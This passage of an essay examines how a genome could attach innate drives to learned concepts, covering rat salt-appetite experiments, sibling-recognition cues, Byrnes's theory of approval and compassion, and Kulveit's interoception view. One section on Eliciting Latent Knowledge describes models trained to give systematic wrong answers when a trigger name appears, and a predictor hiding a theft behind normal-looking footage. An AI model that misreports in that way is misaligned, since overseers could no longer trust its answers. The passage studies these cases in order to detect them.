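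But κ must apply specifically to whatever predicts salt, because a general boost would have made the other two levers more attractive as well. The rat's brain must therefore have recorded that the lever meant salt separately from how unpleasant the salt was. Robinson and Berridge reach the same conclusion, and distinguish the memory of a taste from the memory of how good it was.

Such a record could be in a predictor that Byrnes proposes in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, one that has learned to anticipate the taste of salt. In his account, the predictor gives the same output whenever the lever appears, whatever the rat's condition. The response of the hypothalamus and brainstem changes, because a fixed circuit there makes the expectation of salt attractive when the body is short of it. The genome can build that circuit because the signals of salt shortage and the predictor's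 output line, which the circuit connects, are both in predictable places.

Robinson and Berridge also measured a protein that marks recently active neurons in another 21 rats. The lever and the salt shortage together raised it most in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, which is in the striatum, by up to 1,700 per cent above its normal level. Byrnes places some of his predictors for bodily reactions there. But this region is active in so many kinds of motivation that the match only weakly supports his theory.

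The lever is better evidence against Turner's third premise than the gosling's mother in one important respect. No ancestor of the rat ever met a metal lever that slid out of a wall, so no genome could contain a description of one. Yet the rat's built-in appetite for salt made the lever attractive at once.

### How far ahead a predictor reaches

Rats don't always manage this. In an experiment that Byrnes contrasts with the salt study, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty but not hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty.

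Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, as soon as the lever withdrew. To get the sugar water, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser, open a flap and drink. He suggests that predictors of bodily reactions cover only the next few seconds, whereas a more general sense of how well things are going can extend much further. In a related study, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap, so their lack of appetite affected their behavior only once they were near the food.

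Anthony Dickinson, one of the psychologists behind these experiments, noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth.

Robinson and Berridge also suggest that their rats had a distinct object to be attracted to, while rats in the failed experiments had to choose an action by remembering how it had turned out. Their rats may also have been drawn to a metal lever more easily because another metal lever had already brought them sugar. On either explanation, a learned object can trigger a built-in response without previous reward, but this may happen only when the object is close at hand or vivid in the mind.

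### Brothers, sisters and foster mothers

Caring for a brother is closer to Turner's list than wanting salt is, and some of the cues seem to be known. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides published a study of about 600 people with siblings. They asked participants how often they did favours for a particular sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. They also asked how disgusting participants would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people's siblings.

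The researchers expected two cues to matter. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which in our ancestors' societies was a very reliable sign that the baby was her sibling. A younger child can't have seen his older sister as a newborn, so he has to rely on a weaker cue, such as how long they lived together while he was growing up.

The answers followed this pattern. People who had lived with their sibling for longer were more generous and more averse to incest, but only if they had not seen their mother with that sibling as a newborn. Generosity and sexual aversion varied in the same way, which suggests that both depend on one estimate of kinship. Later studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina supported both cues for generosity. Seeing one's father care for the baby had no effect.

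This result is hard to explain by familiarity alone. If people just became fonder of those they knew well, the years together should have mattered for older siblings too. But the result comes from adults' reports about their childhoods and can't show which brain circuits are involved.

The girl in the earlier example, whose brother was born when she was three, would have had the stronger cue, the sight of her mother nursing him. She would have learned his face in the ordinary way, and that sight would have marked him as someone to care for. But this cue is much more complicated than a moving point of light, because it includes her mother, whom she also had to learn to recognise. If Byrnes's mechanism is involved, it may work in stages, with a predictor trained early in life supplying part of the cue for a later predictor.

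Living together as children can make the system treat unrelated people as siblings, just as a gosling can imprint on a boot. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. They had always known they weren't brother and sister, and everyone expected them to marry, but the sexual aversion remained.

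In a study published in 1998, Keith Kendrick and his colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep, while letting the young animals mix with their own species. As adults, the males strongly preferred the company of females of their foster mother's species, and preferred to mate with them. They still did after three years of living only with their own species. Females' preferences were weaker and changed within a year or two.

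A ram's genome doesn't seem to contain a description of a ewe that he will reliably prefer. He learns what a mate looks like from whoever raises him, so in a normal flock he comes to prefer ewes. Males and females start with much the same experience, but what males learn early becomes almost permanent, while females go on adjusting. This difference fits the idea that a genome can control how long a preference can be changed by learning.

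### Is there really an innate face detector?

Many versions of this theory rely on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eyes. Marblestone told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the colliculus can innately detect faces. Byrnes makes a weaker claim in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He thinks the human colliculus detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that happens to pick out faces, because it is too small and its vision is too coarse for anything better.

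A 2024 study by Gongchen Yu and colleagues makes both claims less secure. The researchers recorded from neurons in the superior colliculus while monkeys looked at pictures. The neurons responded more strongly to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, before the face patches in the cortex become active. The researchers could tell faces from other objects with about 80 per cent accuracy from the combined activity of many neurons. So far, this looks like a fast, crude face detector.

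The researchers then temporarily shut down the relay that carries signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Cells in the superior colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. If the superior colliculus detected faces using its own direct input from the eyes, it should have continued to detect them. In these monkeys, the preference for faces therefore depended on signals that had passed through the visual cortex, which Byrnes believes learns from scratch.

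This doesn't rule out an innate detector. The signals arrived too soon to have come from the face patches, so they must have come from the early stages of the visual cortex. Those stages have a map of the retina at birth, so a detector could still take its input from predictable places. The monkeys had also been looking at faces all their lives, and a newborn's superior colliculus might depend less on the cortex than theirs did. But because the monkeys had that experience, the experiment can't show that their preference was innate.

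Newborn babies provide better evidence of that. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 infants whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the same features scrambled. They had barely had time to learn about faces, although the test doesn't show which part of the brain was responsible. The monkeys that Arcaro's team raised without faces are evidence against an inborn preference for faces, since they later looked more at hands. If they were born with one, it was too weak to last without any faces to look at.

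The mechanism can also work with detectors outside the superior colliculus and for things other than faces. The case for an innate detector is strong for salt, which has its own receptors on the tongue, and for the movement of a walking animal, which chicks hatched in the dark respond to. The case is much weaker for human faces, though many explanations of human social life start from faces.

### Did the genome reach anything inaccessible?

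When a reader raised imprinting, Turner replied that all such examples depend on things the animal can sense directly, which were never inaccessible to the genome. Another reader suggested that a genome could build a face detector and have the brain store the face it sees most often in early childhood, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. Turner accepted that a genome could do this, but doubted that this method would locate the concept of family.

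His reply is correct about the detector, but the predictor has different inputs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Marblestone explained the difference using the example of a spider. A person flinches without any learning when a small dark thing darts towards her, and a predictor learns to anticipate the flinch. The predictor's inputs include the cells that represent spiders in her world model, which also become active when she reads about spiders or when somebody says there is one on her back. Dwarkesh Patel asked how the brain could react to that sentence without any training on it. Marblestone answered that the predictor generalises because its inputs already do. Once those cells are strongly connected to the predictor, anything that activates them can make her shudder.

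The innate detector can't respond to the sentence because it has no access to language. The sentence still triggers a built-in reaction, through a connection that the genome specifies and a learned concept that the genome doesn't contain. If Turner's third premise means that no fixed procedure can connect innate circuitry to a learned concept, the spider example is a counterexample in principle, and the rats' lever is a simple actual case.

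A rival explanation needs no predictor. As one of Turner's readers pointed out, innate detectors might simply trigger rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning would then build up whatever concepts and habits led to those rewards. Turner and Pope prefer an account of this sort, and it can explain imprinting just as well. It has more trouble with the salt experiment, because the rats approached the lever before it had ever led to anything rewarding. One could reply that the rats imagined the taste and found it appealing, but innate circuitry could respond to an imagined taste only if it were connected to their learned model of the world.

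The predictor still doesn't meet Turner's standard for direct specification, because it isn't limited to one concept. A predictor that learns from flinches will respond to the things that make its owner flinch, including wasps and cricket balls as well as spiders. Similarly, a predictor that learns from the sight of one's mother with a newborn learns to recognize particular brothers and sisters, but not the general concept of family, which also includes cousins one has never met.

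How closely a trained predictor matches a concept therefore depends on the detector, and on whether the detector's mistakes are random or systematic. Being cheated remains a difficult case, and Turner found no good cue for it. The wish for other people's approval is also difficult, because people show admiration in different ways, such as a smile, a silence or an invitation.

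## How the desire for approval and status could be built in

In his November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever contrasted knowing one's social standing with smelling, because people have sensors for smells but none for standing. The brain has to do a lot of processing to work out a person's standing. A dinner guest can often tell whether the other guests like her, but she has to infer it from cues such as who laughed at her joke, who looked at a watch and where the host seated her. Even so, almost everyone cares about their standing. Sutskever added that this concern evolved quickly, because he thinks our more sophisticated social desires are fairly recent.

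A smile is an unreliable cue for an innate detector of approval, because people also smile when they are mocking someone, and a stern teacher may show her approval by setting harder work.

### Could people simply learn to want approval?

Approval is useful because adults comfort a child they are pleased with, and people who like her later offer her jobs, lend her money and invite her to parties. A reinforcement learner with no built-in interest in other people's opinions could therefore come to value approval for what it brings, as people come to value banknotes. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a related case about social norms in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. She rejects the prevailing view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and argues that a cultural-evolutionary account fits the evidence better.

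Byrnes is quite sure that the desire to be liked and admired is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he points out that children crave admiration from a very young age, and adults do too, even when it brings no obvious benefit. He would be much more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure government official did, even if the official could do more to advance his goals. He also thinks the desire exists in every culture but varies a lot in strength from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas learned strategies seem to vary less. For example, nearly everyone scratches an itch with their fingernails.

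The claim about culture is weak evidence that the desire is innate, because people everywhere could learn to value approval from the practical benefits it brings. The Tom Hanks example is more of a problem for the learned account. Suppose praise brings a child a biscuit half the time, and she values a biscuit at 1, so praise acquires a learned value of 0.5. If the biscuits then stop, and each unrewarded compliment reduces the value of praise by 10%, 20 compliments will reduce it to about 0.06. On this account, a retired violinist who no longer needs work should soon stop caring about applause. But approval rarely stops bringing benefits altogether, and an occasional benefit might be enough to sustain the desire.

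Byrnes also finds support in people who seem to lack the desire for approval. The psychologist Martha Stout regards frequent appeals for pity as a warning sign of a sociopath, a person with little or no conscience. Most people dislike being seen as pathetic, so they make such appeals sparingly. Byrnes thinks sociopaths get little or no reward from approval itself, so they have little reason to avoid appealing for pity. Some sociopaths are good at winning people's trust and benefit from it, so they have had many chances to learn that approval is useful. If learning this were enough to create the desire, they should have it too. But Byrnes attributes their lack of it to unusually low arousal, which might also weaken learned desires.

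Given these observations, something innate probably contributes to the desire, but it could be fairly simple. A baby might be born enjoying smiles and warm voices, and later learn to want approval because it brings them. In Byrnes's more ambitious theory, innate circuitry has access to how another person seems to feel.

### An echo of another person's feeling

Suppose a man has been punched in the stomach, and one of his predictors has learned to anticipate his cringe. Its input includes signals from cells in the cortex that represent a punch in the stomach and from others that represent him as the victim. When he sees another man take a punch, the "punch" cells are active again but the "me" cells aren't, so the predictor responds more weakly. Byrnes calls this weaker response a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second, and the man doesn't have to try to imagine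 himself in the other's place.

Sutskever similarly suggested in his interview that empathy might emerge because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* also treats empathy as a by-product of how a brain learns to predict reward.

But further learning could remove the echo. The table uses the same learning rule as the gosling example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and weights that start at 0. The target is 1 when the man takes the blow and 0 when he only watches.

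| Event | Predictor's output | Target | New weight for "punch" | New weight for "me" | New weight for "him" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone punches him | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| He sees another man take a punch | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| He sees it again | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The first time he watches, the echo is half as strong as his response would be if he were punched himself. The second time, it is gone. To keep the echo, the brain has to stop updating this predictor while he attends to someone else. It also has to distinguish the echo from feelings about himself, such as dread when he imagines getting into a fight.

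Byrnes tries to solve both problems in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first published in 2024. His solution works like this when someone meets a woman called Zoe:

1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a "thinking of a person" signal in the Steering Subsystem. A learned predictor can also switch it on when nobody is there.
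2. The observer's eyes and thoughts turn to Zoe. For a moment, his brain stops attending to signals from his own body.
3. The cells in his cortex that represent bodily feelings can now settle into whatever pattern best fits his other thoughts. Those thoughts are about Zoe, so if she seems tense, the cells for tension become active.
4. A predictor reads those cells and sends its output to the hypothalamus or brainstem. It has learned what they mean from the observer's own feelings, and it learns only while he is attending to his own body. Zoe's tension therefore doesn't retrain it.
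5. Fixed circuitry combines this output with the "thinking of a person" signal. When both are active, it treats the feeling as someone else's.

The brain needs a separate predictor for what Zoe's presence means for the observer. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, a predictor that takes input from visual cells will learn that the observer is usually stressed when she comes to talk to him. The predictor in step 4 instead responds to how stressed Zoe seems.

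This method can pass on feelings such as pain and arousal because the hypothalamus and brainstem already have signals for them. It doesn't work for mental states that have no such signal. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the observer's cortex can represent the saxophone, but his hypothalamus has no signal for it.

### From sympathy to admiration

Byrnes proposes that one innate circuit turns these echoes into both compassion and spite. It responds to the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure, and to whether the observer regards them as a friend or an enemy. It also responds to a brief jump in the observer's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. If these quantities simply multiply, the reward is

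R = p × f × a × e,

where p is 1 when the "thinking of a person" signal is on and 0 when it is off, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, a is the jump in arousal, and e is the other person's apparent feeling, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. The numbers below are invented, and p is 1 throughout.

| What the observer notices | f | a | e | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
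| A neighbour is enjoying her holiday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A rival is enjoying his holiday | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| The rival has lost his luggage | −0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| The boss looks pleased | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Byrnes thinks the circuit produces a desire for approval because of when it is most active, even though nothing in the formula refers to approval. Another person has the strongest effect on us when she makes eye contact, turns to face us or comes over to say hello. At such moments she is nearly always thinking about us, so if she looks pleased, she is probably pleased with us. Over many encounters, our brains learn to value people being pleased with us more than people being pleased in general.

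This would explain how the genome could produce a desire for approval without a detector for approval. The other person's brain determines whether she is pleased, using whatever standards she has learned, so the genome would not have to specify them. A teenager can want her friends to admire her skateboarding although no ancestor ever saw a skateboard.

Byrnes says that even if one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, the most compassionate people needn't be the ones who want admiration most. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices, but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye. Most of her social rewards therefore come while people are thinking about her, so her desire for admiration becomes stronger than her compassion. Someone who notices every distant voice but avoids eye contact would end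 up with more compassion than desire for admiration. Byrnes suggests that this may be why many autistic people seem to him to have a weak desire for admiration but fairly typical compassion.

Byrnes used to think that we want people to admire us to the extent that we admire them. He now thinks this desire depends on how much is at stake in dealing with them, which is why a boss's praise can matter even to an employee who doesn't much admire her. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him. The simpler account, in which the desire is learned, can explain this just as well, because parents control a child's treats and bedtime and a four-year-old doesn't.

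The formula also relies heavily on f. Byrnes suggests that someone may start to count as a friend by bringing good things, such as food when one is hungry, but he expects many other innate circuits to affect f. Until someone describes those circuits, the theory explains how a person responds to her friends' feelings better than it explains how they became her friends.

### Envy and the empty shelf

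Byrnes's first example in the original 2022 version of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* was envy. He offered a deliberately oversimplified rule: if I am not happy and an echo indicates that someone else is, issue a negative reward. Under this rule, a boy who sees his sister enjoying a juice box would feel bad because his brain registers her pleasure while he has none.

By July 2024 Byrnes doubted that envy was a social instinct. If the boy went to buy juice and found the shelf empty because the factory had burned down, he might feel much the same frustration. Nobody would call it envy, because nobody else would have juice either. Perhaps his sister's juice just reminds him vividly of something he wants and can't have, in which case the feeling doesn't require him to feel an echo of her pleasure.

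The two explanations predict different things if the sister hates her juice. Under the original rule, the boy's envy should fade when he sees her grimace. If he is just craving juice, his envy should persist as long as he still expects to like the juice.

The compassion circuit doesn't fill the gap. It can explain why we resent a rival's success, because f is negative, but it makes a friend's success pleasant. In 1988 the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues described how someone who outperforms us at something we care about threatens our self-esteem more if they are close to us. A novelist may be happier about a stranger's prize than about her best friend's. For Byrnes's formula to fit such cases, the friend would have to count briefly as an enemy, or some other circuit would have to outweigh the pleasure.

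### Shame before an absent scientist

Marblestone applied the theory to himself on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025. He had been describing energy-based models, a type of AI model that the scientist Yann LeCun favours, and he imagined LeCun listening and complaining that he had described them badly. The thought would make him want to hide, yet evolution could not have encoded any information about LeCun, podcasts or important scientists.

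In Byrnes's theory, Marblestone's concept of LeCun can switch on the "thinking of a person" signal through a learned predictor, even though LeCun isn't in the room. The idea of LeCun being annoyed produces an echo of displeasure. His importance raises arousal, which multiplies that displeasure, and the result is a negative reward. This doesn't fully explain the urge to hide, though Byrnes suggests that looking away or covering one's face may help by reducing arousal.

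Marblestone's explanation is slightly different. He supposes that the Steering Subsystem has some crude innate cues to friendliness and social status, and that the cortical cells that matter for status are the ones that help predict those cues. Byrnes's route to approval needs only signs of a person and an echo of a feeling, not an innate cue to status. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question, but he also calls the theory "very speculative" and says it is hard to state exactly what the next experiment should be.

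In essays since November 2025, Byrnes has used the term "Approval Reward" for the circuit's effect on our wish to please others. He emphasises that a person can receive this reward just by thinking. For example, if you suddenly realise that an important colleague's confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, you feel the pleasure now, although nothing new has reached your senses. Most reward functions in textbooks score what a learner does or what happens to it. Byrnes proposes that the brain's reward function also depends on some of what the learner is thinking, through predictors whose outputs arrive at known places.

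He believes that people use this to reward themselves constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, by briefly imagining how they look to someone they admire. He equates the resulting pleasure with some kinds of pride. The figure is a guess. The idea could explain why people feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when they are sure nobody will find out. Imagined disapproval can still trigger the circuit, just as a spider in a sealed box can make someone anxious.

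A reader found a gap in Byrnes's use of Approval Reward to explain why people punish those who break social norms. If nobody has yet seen such punishment, nobody has learned that it wins approval, so the wish for approval can't start the practice. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts of interest might start it. For example, two sisters get angry over whether the family will have pizza or sushi, and onlookers learn that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Someone can then show that she values honesty by getting angry at liars. This is plausible, but it adds a stage of social learning much like those in cultural explanations of norms.

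### Mice that miss company

Experiments on mice show that the hypothalamus contains circuits for social behaviour. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and their colleagues used light to activate neurons in one small part of it, which made male mice attack females and even inanimate objects. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and their colleagues activated a different group of hypothalamic neurons in males, which made the mice groom pups. Byrnes cites such research as a reason to expect that human social drives also start in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

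The clearest example of a social need comes from a 2025 *Nature* study by Ding Liu, Dulac and their colleagues. Mice that have been alone interact more than usual when they meet other mice again, much as a hungry animal eats more. The researchers found one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active during isolation and promotes the search for company, and another that is active during the reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough. Without touch, the reunion did not satisfy the need.

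A genome can build in a desire for company, and mice have a sensor in the skin that detects company. This desire is easier to explain than a desire for approval, because a mouse can feel another body against its own without representing what the other mouse thinks of it.

Rodents also help one another selectively. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* mentions a 2014 experiment in which Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues let rats release a trapped rat. Rats that had grown up with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own, so experience seems to determine whom they treat as a friend. In 2025 Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and their colleagues reported that mice groom an unconscious companion and then bite its mouth or pull its tongue, which can open its airway. They did this more for familiar mice, and the behavior depended on hypothalamic neurons that release oxytocin.

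Neither result requires an echo of the other animal's feelings. Byrnes himself points out that rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. An unconscious mouse is limp and silent, so a fairly simple detector might be enough to trigger the rescue.

Two studies of aggression come closer to showing an echo. In 2023, Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and their colleagues found hypothalamic neurons that are active both when a mouse fights and when it watches other mice fight. In 2024, Amit Vinograd, Anderson and their colleagues reported that a pattern of hypothalamic activity known from fighting mice also appears in mice that are only watching. So the hypothalamus receives information about what other animals are doing, and processes it with some of the cells that are active when the mouse itself fights. But the sights, sounds or smells of a fight might activate these cells through innate connections.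 If mice that had never fought showed the same activity, a predictor trained on their own fights couldn't explain it.

### Looking for the circuit in people

Much less is clear in humans, because the hypothalamus is small and deep in the brain, where ordinary scanners show little detail. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons for his friend-or-enemy variable in any species, and he can only guess where the "thinking of a person" signal might be. He is confident about innate detectors and learned predictors, fairly confident about the echo, and much less confident about the compassion circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the third version of his paper based on the essay, still presents the theory as a sketch.

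People born unable to feel pain offer a partial test of Byrnes's theory. They have never had the reactions that would train a predictor of pain, so they should have a weaker echo when they see someone else get hurt. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues studied 12 such people. When they couldn't see or hear the victim react, they judged injuries to be less painful than other people did and had weaker emotional reactions. They could still recognise pain in a face about as well as anyone. This fits Byrnes's theory fairly well, because they do know what distress feels like and could have learned to associate it with such faces. But it also fits the simpler idea that people judge an injury by remembering their own.

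A stronger test would be to look for a group of neurons that respond to all of a person's face, voice and touch, and also when an animal expects company. Silencing them should weaken the animal's response to another animal's pleasure or distress but leave its response to food unchanged. If the different cues activated separate circuits with no shared signal, Byrnes would have to revise the first step of his account.

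His claim that compassion and the wish for admiration depend on the same circuit is easier to refute. A drug or injury that eliminated one in adults but left the other intact would count against it, at least if the effect appeared too quickly for new learning to explain it. He also tentatively predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

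Stronger evidence against the theory would be an innate reaction to what someone else sees or believes, regardless of what that person seems to feel, because Byrnes's circuit can respond only to feelings. Being ignored may be a difficult case, because it hurts even when the stranger ignoring you shows neither pleasure nor displeasure. Byrnes could reply that the brain has learned to expect warmth from people and treats its absence as disapproval, or that the hurt comes from a separate need for company. Observations of behaviour alone are unlikely to refute the theory, because it allows for so many learned inputs and possible extra circuits that it can accommodate a great deal of ordinary social life.

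## Pointing by examples, bodily states or a coarse built-in model

In Byrnes's theory, a concept acquires value because an innate detector responds while the brain is learning about what the concept represents. Readers of Turner's essay proposed other ways for a genome to pick out a learned concept. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, suggested that the genome could store a few examples and have the finished brain search for whatever fits them. Jan Kulveit argued that control systems older than the cortex already link the genome to learned concepts. Vanessa Kosoy proposed that people start life with a simple model of the world and that their values refer to it.

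### Ten pictures of a tree

Gao offered an example that he called dumb and didn't expect to be true. In it, the genome stores a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain has formed, a built-in procedure runs the pictures through the brain and picks the neuron that responds most strongly. That neuron can then drive a reward. The genome specifies "tree" by examples, so it doesn't have to define a tree or encode where in the brain to find the neuron.

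Let hᵢ(x) be the response of neuron i to example x, and let yₖ be +1 if the concept applies to example k and −1 if it doesn't. The procedure chooses the neuron with the highest score

Σ yₖ hᵢ(xₖ).

The rule is the same in every brain but can pick out a different neuron in each. If it works, Turner is wrong that circuitry fixed before learning can read only from predictable locations.

Ten pictures would be too few to single out one cell in a human cortex if each neuron either responded or didn't. Ten yes-or-no responses make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so among 10 billion cells, about 10 million would share each pattern on average. Giving every cell a unique pattern would take at least 34 pictures. Real neurons respond in degrees, so each picture can distinguish more of them, and if many cells represent trees, finding any one of them is enough. But a cell that responds to anything green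 could also respond strongly to ten pictures of trees, so the set needs counterexamples such as lawns.

Gao thought a genome could point to even the concept of death this way, because death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to affect anything. The table shows how some concepts score on three tests of this kind.

| Concept | Can follow a grave injury | Ends movement | Ends influence over others | Score |
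|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent coma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dreamless sleep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lameness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The innate specification fits permanent coma as well as it fits death, but an animal that dreads both equally loses nothing by it. Gao argues that the brain already has distinct concepts, so the genome only has to indicate roughly which one. He gives the same answer to the objection that cultures understand death too differently for this to work, since people who believe in ghosts and people who don't can agree that a dead lion is no longer a threat.

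Turner had a better objection, that many of the concepts in such tests are inaccessible too. Pain has its own nerve fibres, and cells in the eye respond to motion, but nothing in the body senses a loss of influence. Without the column for loss of influence, death and being knocked out by a fall both score 2.

The examples also have to get into the brain. Pictures of trees could enter through the visual system, at a place the genome can specify, but a picture of a dead lion could just as well show a sleeping one. Alternatively, an innate detector could mark real examples as the animal comes across them, which would make this the same mechanism as Byrnes's predictor. A stored set of examples would be a different mechanism, because the animal wouldn't have to meet any during its life, but Gao gave no evidence that brains contain such a set.

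Another reader suggested using the relations between concepts, citing Codenames, a party game in which players link words by meaning. The genome can specify in advance where signals such as heat on the elbow will arrive. If it also encoded how far every other concept lies from these signals, those distances could be used to locate the concepts, much as a surveyor can locate a tree on a map from its distances to three known points. Turner's objection from blindness counts against using physical distances across the cortex, but less against using distances in meaning, since *person* is presumably close to *voice* for a blind woman wherever the relevant cells are. A circuit would still need a way to measure closeness in meaning, and the reader didn't propose one.

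### The diamond and the photograph

Gao compared his procedure to the most naive solution to a problem in AI alignment called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem in a 2021 report of that name. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and left a photograph of it in front of the lens, the predictor could represent the theft internally while correctly forecasting footage that looks normal. The problem is to train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

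People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters would get all of those cases right. One translates what the predictor represents, while the other works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people, and the training answers don't cover those cases. The naive solution is to train on the cases people understand and hope to get the translator.

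A genome that specifies concepts by example has the same problem. Any set of ancestral examples that fits "my child is well" will probably also fit "my child looks well". Human parents seem to end up with a concept closer to the first, since a bad blood test alarms them even when the child looks fine. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that stored examples are responsible.

Researchers have tried similar methods on language models. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), used a constraint and no labelled answers at all. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on pairs of opposite statements. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to a statement and p⁻ the probability it gives to the opposite, training minimises

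[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from setting both to 0.5 every time. On average, this method gave slightly more accurate answers than asking the models directly.

But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the constraint as well as truth does. In one test they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the probe tended to pick up the added word instead of whether the review was favourable. Gao's proposal could fail in the same way, because a concept can meet every stored constraint and still be the wrong one.

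Labelled examples have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Their best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap in performance between contexts where the model answered truthfully and contexts where it didn't, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. So Gao was probably right to guess that pointing by examples works in many current networks. But the researchers knew the correct answers, and ELK is hardest when nobody does, as may happen with the far more capable systems that worried Gao.

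A more ambitious approach is to search for an explanation of the predictor's forecasts. In training, the forecast footage looks safe because the diamond is safe. If a new forecast also looks safe but that explanation doesn't account for it, something may be wrong. Ramana Kumar was unsure what progress this represented. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and these conditions conflict. It seemed to him that the approach simply defined knowledge in terms of such explanations, so that ELK counted as solved because one can search for them.

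### Goals older than the cortex

Jan Kulveit, co-founder of a research group that works on the mathematics of systems made up of people and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), thought that Turner's account left out most of evolutionary history. He argued that genomes were specifying complicated goals long before any animal had a cortex. A single cell reliably grows into an elephant of the right shape, and organisms without nerve cells find food and avoid danger. When the cortex evolved, the genome could connect it to circuits that already pursued goals such as "eat", so the genome didn't have to find those goals inside a learned world model.

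The connection runs mainly through *interoception*, the brain's sense of the state of its own body. The brainstem can do much of what this requires. According to *How to evolve a brain* (2022), it controls breathing and heartbeat, processes quite sophisticated information about the body, and can adjust behaviour to suit the body's condition.

When a woman sees a lion, older circuits release chemicals, her heart pounds, and her brain senses the change. Her cortex learns partly by predicting such signals, so as it learns about lions it also learns how her body reacts to them. In a later review of Turner's essay, Kulveit concluded that learned concepts are connected to the older circuits by default, which leaves little for the genome to connect afterwards. He invited readers to check this by thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, since the thought alone sets off the body's fear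 circuits.

Kulveit's account draws on *predictive processing*, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce the errors, either by changing the prediction or by acting to change the input. A *prior* is what a brain expects before it gets any evidence, and experience normally revises it. Kulveit proposes that the genome sets some priors that experience can't revise, such as the expectation of not being hungry. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of this theory, calls these *fixed priors*.

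Body temperature makes the arithmetic simple. Let m be the fixed prior, s the temperature the sensors report and μ the brain's estimate. The error is

½a(μ − m)² + ½c(s − μ)²,

where a and c are the weights on the prior and the senses. Take m = 37 °C, a = 9 and c = 1, and put a man on a cold beach with s = 36 °C. The estimate that minimises the error is (9 × 37 + 36) ÷ 10 = 36.9, which leaves an error of 0.45. No further change of mind can reduce it, but if he puts on a coat and warms up to 37 °C, the error falls to zero. If the prior could learn, it could drift down to 36 instead. The error would vanish, and he would have no reason to fetch the coat.

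Taken literally, the formula implies that he believes he is nearly at his normal temperature, whereas people who are cold usually know it. A fuller model would have to separate what he believes from what he aims for. But the formula shows how the genome can specify only temperature and still make coats matter, because anyone who learns to predict his own temperature will learn about coats.

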